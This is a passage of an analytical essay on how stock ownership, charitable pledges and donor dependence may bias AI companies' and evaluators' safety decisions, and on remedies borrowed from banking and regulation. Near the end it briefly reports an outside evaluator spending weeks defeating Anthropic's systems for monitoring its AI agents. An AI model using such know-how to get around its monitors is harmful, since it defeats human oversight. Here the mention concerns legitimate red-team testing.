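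To see how strong the incentive could be even after a pledge, suppose a founder cares only about saving lives and counts every life equally. At the offer price, the founders' pledge, the staff pledges, the company match and the fund were together worth about $248 billion. A delay that cut the share price by 5% would reduce that total by $12.4 billion. If charities could save one life for every $5,000 (an invented figure), they would save 2.5 million fewer lives. The founder would accept the delay only if it reduced the chance of an AI disaster that kills all eight billion people by at least 0.03 percentage points.

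That is a tenth of the reduction that the purely selfish founder required to accept the same delay, but ten times what was required by the founder who valued the rest of humanity at 99 times his own life and thought only about his private wealth. A very generous person can demand more evidence for a delay than a moderately selfish one, because he weighs the delay against the millions of lives he expects to save with the money.

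The cost of saving a life probably rises as charities receive more money. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned that if large Anthropic donations were coming to the charities he supports, his own dollars would do more good before they arrived, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* By the same logic, the last 5% of a $248 billion pool should do much less good than the first. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that spending charitable money well is hard. If the last dollars saved one life per $50,000, the founder would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.003 points.

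Additional donations lose value more slowly in a large field such as global health than in a small one such as AI safety research, which may soon run short of good projects. However, donors who fund AI safety can find a more tempting excuse, that a delay would make the world more dangerous by shrinking the research budget. This could be true if the delay achieved nothing, but the excuse gives them another motive to conclude that the delay would achieve nothing.

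The lawsuit and valuation experiments didn't test whether people distort evidence to benefit a charity. But advisers on a fixed fee still leaned towards their clients, so a donor might become biased even if she gains nothing.

### Safety groups that depend on donated stock

According to UA.News, TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. The sums could far exceed what the movement's existing funders give. When the founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion earlier in 2026, Transformer calculated that it was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving, one of the largest of these funders, had ever given away. At the offer price, the pledge was worth three times as much.

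Some of the groups expected to receive this money judge whether Anthropic's models are safe. Suppose an evaluator gets $20 million of its $30 million budget from Anthropic employees and is about to publish a harsh report. If the report cuts the share price by 10% and gifts fall in proportion, the evaluator loses $2 million. If a quarter of those donors also stop giving because they think the report was unfair, it loses another $4.5 million. The evaluator's staff could worry more about upsetting donors than about the share price, even if no donor threatened to stop giving.

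Transformer reported that a user of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted AI industry donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion on the forum, raised the related problem that donors from one company will probably share many opinions, including a favourable view of their employer. Groups that want to stop AI development may then get very little, while groups that work with the companies grow. Over time, the groups that work with the companies would employ more of the people journalists and officials consult about AI.

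Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has publicly claimed that Coefficient Giving declined to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A funder can also turn down a protest group because it doubts the group's tactics, so the refusal alone is weak evidence for her claim. Transformer, which has disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, also has an interest in the subject.

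In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that the evaluator METR ultimately depends on the Anthropic stock of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Coefficient Giving's biggest funder. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim but did not check whether it was true. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, and 0.8% would have been worth over $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation.

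Moskovitz replied that all the shares were in the couple's foundation, with "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR says it refuses funding from Anthropic or any other AI developer, though developers give it a lot of free access to their models for testing.

These answers cover private gain and direct payments from the companies. They leave open whether a foundation that owns Anthropic stock, and can make more grants when the price rises, has a charitable interest in good news about Anthropic. No one has shown that such an interest changed any of METR's findings, or that the money METR received came from selling Anthropic stock.

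Coefficient Giving says it increasingly works with other donors and has raised more than $300 million from them for global health and wellbeing in the last few years. More donors would make a charity less dependent on Moskovitz, but not on Anthropic if most of the new donors worked there.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires independent bodies that review the company's safety claims to have no financial interest in it, Transformer reported. A group that still held donated Anthropic shares would seem to break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a group that holds no shares but gets most of its budget from Anthropic employees. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's 2026 revision, acknowledged that staff could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do these reviews.

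Safety groups have seen the risk of relying on one fortune. The FTX Foundation promised grants through its Future Fund, but the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and some charities had to return money. Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic equity, even if the company failed. But a charity can still lose money it expects but hasn't received. Canelakes reported that the estimated value of the fund, the staff pledges and the match fell from $156 billion to $144 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday. A group that had hired researchers because it expected those pledges would have had its own reason to hope Anthropic did better.

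## Ways to weaken the link between pay and risk decisions

Donating shares may not remove the link between pay and risk decisions, because donation is voluntary and a donor may still hope that the price rises. Companies and governments can also change how staff earn equity, who takes part in decisions about risk, and what a company loses after an accident. These remedies can affect people's choices, their beliefs, or who stays and speaks up, but some improve one of these and make another worse.

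### Deferral and clawback

Deferral makes an employee wait several years to collect her pay or sell her shares. Clawback lets the company take back pay she has already received. Both are meant to influence her decisions about risk by making her pay for damage that appears late.

Suppose a decision would raise the value of a shareholder's stake by 5% but could cause a disaster that makes her shares worthless. If she considered only her own money, she would accept a risk of disaster of up to 4.8%. If she could sell half her shares after the gain, before any damage came to light, she would accept up to about 9.5%. Requiring her to keep all her shares for five years would hold the limit at 4.8%, provided the damage came to light in that time.

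Governments tried to weaken this link for bankers after the 2008 crisis. In September 2009, G-20 leaders promised international pay standards to end practices that encourage excessive risk-taking (Bebchuk 2009, *Fixing Bankers' Pay*). European rules now generally make banks defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks. In the US, the Federal Reserve began supervising executive pay as part of its work on bank safety (Bebchuk 2010, *Why Bankers' Pay is the Government's Business*). Congress told regulators in 2010 to write detailed rules on incentive pay, but they still hadn't finished when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. That bank had linked its senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

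It's hard to tell whether deferral made other banks safer, because regulators also made them hold much more capital in the same years. Clawback has at least cost some executives money. In 2017 Wells Fargo's board took back about $75 million from two former executives after staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.

Anthropic must already have a limited clawback policy because it is listed on the Nasdaq. If it has to correct its accounts, it must recover any incentive pay that executives received because of the error. The requirement doesn't cover equity that vests only with time, and an unsafe release wouldn't trigger it unless the accounts were also wrong.

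An AI company could write a broader policy for taking back shares, but a vague one might silence critics. If the policy covered "conduct harmful to the company", a former employee who published a warning would face much the same threat as OpenAI's departing staff did in 2024. A safer policy would apply only after an independent investigation found that the employee had hidden or ignored a danger.

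Long deferral can also discourage people from criticising their company. The Cato Institute describes two proposals to restrict executives' equity, one for a period of years and the other until retirement. Under such restrictions, a researcher who resigned to criticise her company would still own shares that her criticism could make less valuable.

Clawback agreements do not directly deter accidents that would cause human extinction. An executive who would have to return $20 million after an accident that killed a thousand people has another reason to prevent it. If the accident killed everyone, she would lose her life and all her money with or without the agreement. Clawback can still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly if the carelessness that causes smaller accidents also causes larger ones.

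### Pay that loses value in a disaster

In *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann argued that paying bankers later would leave another problem unsolved, because equity gives executives a share of a bank's gains while protecting them from losses that fall on other people with money in it.

A bank with $100 billion of assets might owe $90 billion to depositors and bondholders, which leaves $10 billion for shareholders. If it makes a bet that is equally likely to gain $12 billion or lose $20 billion, shareholders end up with either $22 billion or nothing. That averages $11 billion, so they favor the bet, but the bank's assets shrink by $4 billion on average. An executive with 1% of the shares gains $10 million on average, while one with 1% of both the shares and the debts loses $40 million.

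Bebchuk and Spamann proposed linking bank executives' pay to a mix of the bank's securities, including its debt. An executive would then share bondholders' losses as well as shareholders' gains, which should change her choices even if her beliefs stay the same.

Copying this directly would do little at an AI company, because most victims of an AI disaster would not be its bondholders. The company would need to link pay to the harm itself. For example, it could put $10 million into an account for each senior executive and pay it out after ten years, unless an independent panel found that the company had caused a serious accident.

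The table shows how much risk an executive with $10 million in shares would accept for a release that raises the share price by 5%, if she considered only her own money.

| Possible accident | Threshold with shares only | Threshold with shares and the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts the share price by 10% | 33% | 4.3% |
| Makes the shares worthless | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Kills everyone, including her | The account adds no further loss | The account adds no further loss |

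The account helps most with accidents that hurt the public badly but barely affect the share price. With $10 million at stake, executives would also have a reason to hide an accident or dispute its cause, so the panel would need its own access to the company's records.

Executive pensions may also do less to make managers cautious than some economists had thought, because this debt-like pay is often held in company stock. Those economists had reasoned that a company owes managers their pensions much as it owes money to its creditors. *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay* examined data on thousands of executives and estimated that more than one in three had retirement benefits invested entirely in their company's stock. Many also received most of the money soon after leaving, so later losses could hardly affect them.

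### Cash for safety staff

A company could stop giving equity to the people who decide whether its models are safe, without changing executives' pay. *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* (2024) proposes this because these evaluators' equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building models.

Paying reviewers in cash instead of shares addresses both what they decide and what they believe, since they lose nothing when the share price falls and have less reason to hope that a worrying result is wrong. It does less for people who want to leave. If a cash bonus vests over four years, an employee who resigns still gives up the unpaid part.

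If safety reviewers received no equity, the company would have to raise their cash pay to match, or safety work would pay much worse than other research. Replacing $2 million of stock a year for each of 300 reviewers would cost $600 million a year, less than half a percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic held before its listing.

Reviewers also own shares from earlier jobs at the company. Anthropic could swap these for a diversified fund, which would nearly remove the conflict over its own releases. Suppose a reviewer has $10 million in a fund that holds 30% AI stocks, including 2% in Anthropic. A delay that cuts Anthropic's price by 5% would cost her $10,000, compared with $500,000 if she had kept the $10 million in Anthropic shares. But an industry-wide pause that cuts all AI stocks by 20% would still cost her $600,000. Carlsmith acknowledged in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*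 that his other AI-related investments could also distort his incentives.

The company would also have to decide who counts as a reviewer. An engineer who builds the safeguards can influence the result as much as the person who signs the report, and people often move between teams. If joining a safety team required selling company stock, engineers who expected the stock to rise would be less willing to join.

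One reader of the proposal saw a case for keeping equity, because completely incorruptible reviewers could send a stronger warning by recommending a delay that cost them money. The reader still concluded that companies should ideally pay reviewers in cash, given how these companies work in practice.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. But METR is an outside evaluator, and she didn't have to persuade an employer to replace the money.

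### Keeping shareholders out of the decision

William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams for three years before resigning, argued in *Principles for the AGI Race* that any decision that risks disaster should at least involve people without a conflict of interest, rather than being made only by people with vast amounts of money or power at stake.

Saunders also doubted that taking away the money would be enough. He thought people who have spent years building something and trying to make it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might fail. This fits the experiments in which advisers favoured their clients even when they were paid a fixed fee. A company that follows his principle therefore needs some people from outside the project, as well as some without shares.

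He applied this to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A Safety Advisory Group advised on whether a model was safe enough to deploy, but the chief executive could overrule it. Saunders was uncomfortable with this even after OpenAI agreed to staff demands that it commit to reducing the danger of models at the highest risk levels before releasing them.

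Recusal goes further by keeping a person with a conflict out of the decision. US law makes it a crime for a federal official to take a substantial part in a specific matter that would affect her own finances, unless she has a waiver or an exemption applies. The law counts her spouse's interests too, so someone in Holden Karnofsky's position generally couldn't decide a matter that affected Anthropic's value. The rules have long exempted holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded stock for many matters. An official who has to sell larger holdings can often postpone capital gains tax by putting the proceeds into government bonds or a diversified fund.

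If Anthropic adopted the $15,000 limit for release decisions, it would exclude almost everyone who understands the model. Drug regulation offers a more practical arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts about many new drugs, and the conflict-of-interest law covers these experts too. The agency can grant a waiver to an expert with a financial interest if it needs her knowledge badly enough, but it must publish and explain the waiver. FDA officials, who generally can't own shares in drug companies, then make the decision.

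An AI company could let researchers who own shares present evidence and answer questions, then have directors without shares decide whether to approve a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose such directors, though it has also chosen some who own stock. Directors without shares can still approve a dangerous model if shareholding staff choose which test results the board sees. Staff can also refuse to accept a decision, as OpenAI's did in 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman.

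### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can reduce the directors' dependence on staff reports. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

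Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can make METR remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can tell the public if it thinks a removal was unjustified. Evaluators with less access have less freedom to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, currently needs Anthropic's approval to release its review.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared this arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Unlike large banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

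In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from AI that does AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR therefore doesn't approve everything it reviews, although a critical review doesn't show whether Anthropic changed its decision afterwards.

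Outside evaluators can bring people with no shares in the company into the decision, provide estimates from people who haven't spent years on the project, and give worried staff someone to talk to. The last of these depends on whether staff feel safe talking to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

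Evaluators also need funding. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading developers, so it can't come to depend on gifts of Anthropic stock from staff. METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so an evaluator can apparently find other funders, at least while public interest is high.

SecureBio accepts payment from companies for some of its assessments. It discloses which ones they paid for and never lets payment depend on the results. But even a fixed payment can give an evaluator, like an auditor, a reason to keep a customer happy.

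Accenture has a larger conflict of interest. Anthropic chose the consulting firm as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement, reported by Infobae, that evaluators be financially independent of the company they assess. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with a developer.

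A government could partly solve this problem by charging every developer a fee and assigning evaluators itself. Evaluators would then keep their funding even if they wrote harsh reports. They might still hope for well-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate, so the rules would also need to cover job offers, as the law on federal officials already does.

### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is easier to adopt than any of these changes. A company could state in each risk report how much of its stock the reviewers own, and readers could then decide how much to trust them. The reviewers would keep the same incentives, so disclosure helps only if readers correct for the bias and reviewers don't become more biased in response.

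Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that both conditions can fail. In their experiment, some students estimated the value of jars of coins after seeing each jar briefly from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely before suggesting a value to an estimator.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation, reports an experiment with 147 students in which advisers helped estimators guess how much money was in jars. The jars held $18.16 on average. The researchers paid one group of advisers when their estimators guessed accurately and two other groups when their estimators guessed high. They told estimators about this conflict of interest in only one of those two groups.

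| How the researchers paid the adviser | Average advice |
| --- | --- |
| For accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 |
| For high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 |

The advisers also gave private estimates and were paid for accurate ones. Advisers with a conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed when the conflict wasn't disclosed, and more than $7 more when it was. (These figures leave out two extreme suggestions, $0.01 and $4,000, from the same adviser.) Estimators didn't correct enough for the greater exaggeration, so they earned less when they knew about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

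The researchers suggested two reasons why disclosure made advisers exaggerate. An adviser might expect the other person to discount her advice, and exaggerate to compensate. She might also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviewed later experiments in which people judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. After disclosure, some advisers reduced the bias in their advice, but more increased it.

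Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. In another experiment, advisers earned a prize only if the other person chose the worse of two dice games. When advisers recommended that game, 52% of people followed the advice if the prize was not disclosed, and 81% did if it was. People who were told about the prize trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. A junior director might feel the same discomfort questioning a respected safety researcher who had just disclosed that she owned $10 million of stock.

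The experiments involved small sums and mostly strangers, whereas an AI researcher has a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations and still warned that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, noted that laboratory results disagree. They thought disclosure worked best in experiments that made the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. An honest researcher who underestimates a danger is much harder to spot than an adviser in those experiments.

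A company can make disclosure less harmful. People in the dice experiments followed bad advice less often when they learned of the adviser's conflict of interest from someone else, decided in private or had time to think. Directors could get a list of the staff's holdings from the company's lawyers, read an independent evaluator's report as well as the staff's, and vote the next day without the staff present.

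### Liability and insurance

Liability changes how much a company loses if it harms people. This can affect staff who own shares, because a large payment to victims reduces the share price. Liability mainly influences the choices people make, and it has little direct effect on a reviewer paid in cash.

The $100 billion company in the earlier example would accept a 23% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to gain $30 billion. Suppose the law made it buy insurance for $200 billion of damage beyond its own value. If the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected payout, the release would be worthwhile for shareholders only if the risk was below 30 / (30 + 100 + 200), or about 9%.

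Insurance could also make risk estimates more accurate, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. But insurers have little data on past AI disasters and might copy the company's own estimate. If the true risk is 5% and the insurer thinks it is 1%, the premium in the example is $2 billion instead of $10 billion.

American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, but the law also caps their total liability. AI companies may struggle to buy even that much cover, since Anthropic has warned investors that insurers have limited capacity. A court could instead award extra damages for small accidents that signal a risk of larger ones. If the same kind of carelessness causes one $1 trillion disaster for every thousand minor accidents, adding $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident would make the company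 pay for the disaster in advance.

Saunders thought liability would not address the most likely cause of a catastrophe, which he expected to be someone miscalculating the risk or not believing in it, rather than knowingly ignoring it. He criticised Anthropic for suggesting, in a letter about California's proposed SB 1047 law, that sceptics under a liability-based system could decline to take precautions "at their own peril", when the public would share that peril. His objection is persuasive for sincere mistakes, but liability can still make executives pay for more tests before they decide what to believe.

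### What the remedies cost

If only one company adopts strict pay rules, it may lose staff to a competitor that still offers ordinary equity. *Paying for Risk* describes this problem in banking, where employees can move to firms with looser rules. It recommends limiting such moves and restricting what new employers can pay people to make up for losses tied to their earlier work. Otherwise, a banker who loses deferred pay after a bad bet can recover it by changing jobs.

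California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so AI companies there would struggle to limit staff moves to rivals. An agreement among these companies on how to pay researchers could also break competition law. A government rule covering every developer would avoid both problems, but foreign companies could still offer better terms. In 2025, British regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses to four years, partly to make London more competitive.

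Unlike a fixed salary, equity also gives staff a financial reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company and to stay in a difficult job until a long project succeeds. This is a better argument for giving shares to engineers than to the reviewers who decide whether the engineers' work is safe, because reviewers can be committed to accurate assessments without owning shares.

Outsiders usually know less about a model than the people who built it, so they can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. But they can also notice things insiders have overlooked. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Better access helps outsiders learn more about a model, although someone who shares an office with the staff for years may start to think like them.

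### One release decision

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion combines several of these remedies before it tests a new model. It pays its safety reviewers in cash and moves their existing shares into a diversified fund. Outside evaluators with employee-level access write down their own risk estimate before they see the reviewers'. Three directors who own no shares hear from the founders, then decide in private. Executives must keep their shares for five years, and each forfeits a $10 million account after a serious accident. The company publishes a rule in advance that it will release the model only if both teams estimate the risk to be below 1%.

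The reviewers estimate 0.6% and the evaluators 2%, so the directors delay the release for three months. The share price falls by 5%.

| Person | Loss from the delay | Conflict that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder with $20 billion in stock | $1 billion | She runs the company and can influence what the directors see |
| Engineer with $10 million in stock | $500,000 | She could threaten to resign unless the directors change their minds |
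| Reviewer with $10 million in the fund | About $10,000 | Her managers control her job, and her friends own stock |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing directly | She may want continued access or a job at the company |
| Director without shares | Nothing directly | She may want to keep her seat and avoid a staff revolt |

Requiring two low estimates makes a mistake less likely only if the teams work independently. If each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, both will miss it 9% of the time. If the evaluators only reread the reviewers' test results, both could miss it nearly 30% of the time. The rule also delays more safe models. If each team independently objects to 10% of safe models, at least one will object to 19% of them.

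The directors could reduce false alarms by asking the two teams to explain their disagreement and run another test together, but they would have to prevent the founders from repeating tests until one came out well. During the three months, a competitor without these rules could release a similar model. The founder, with a billion dollars at stake, would then have a reason to tell the directors that waiting longer was pointless.
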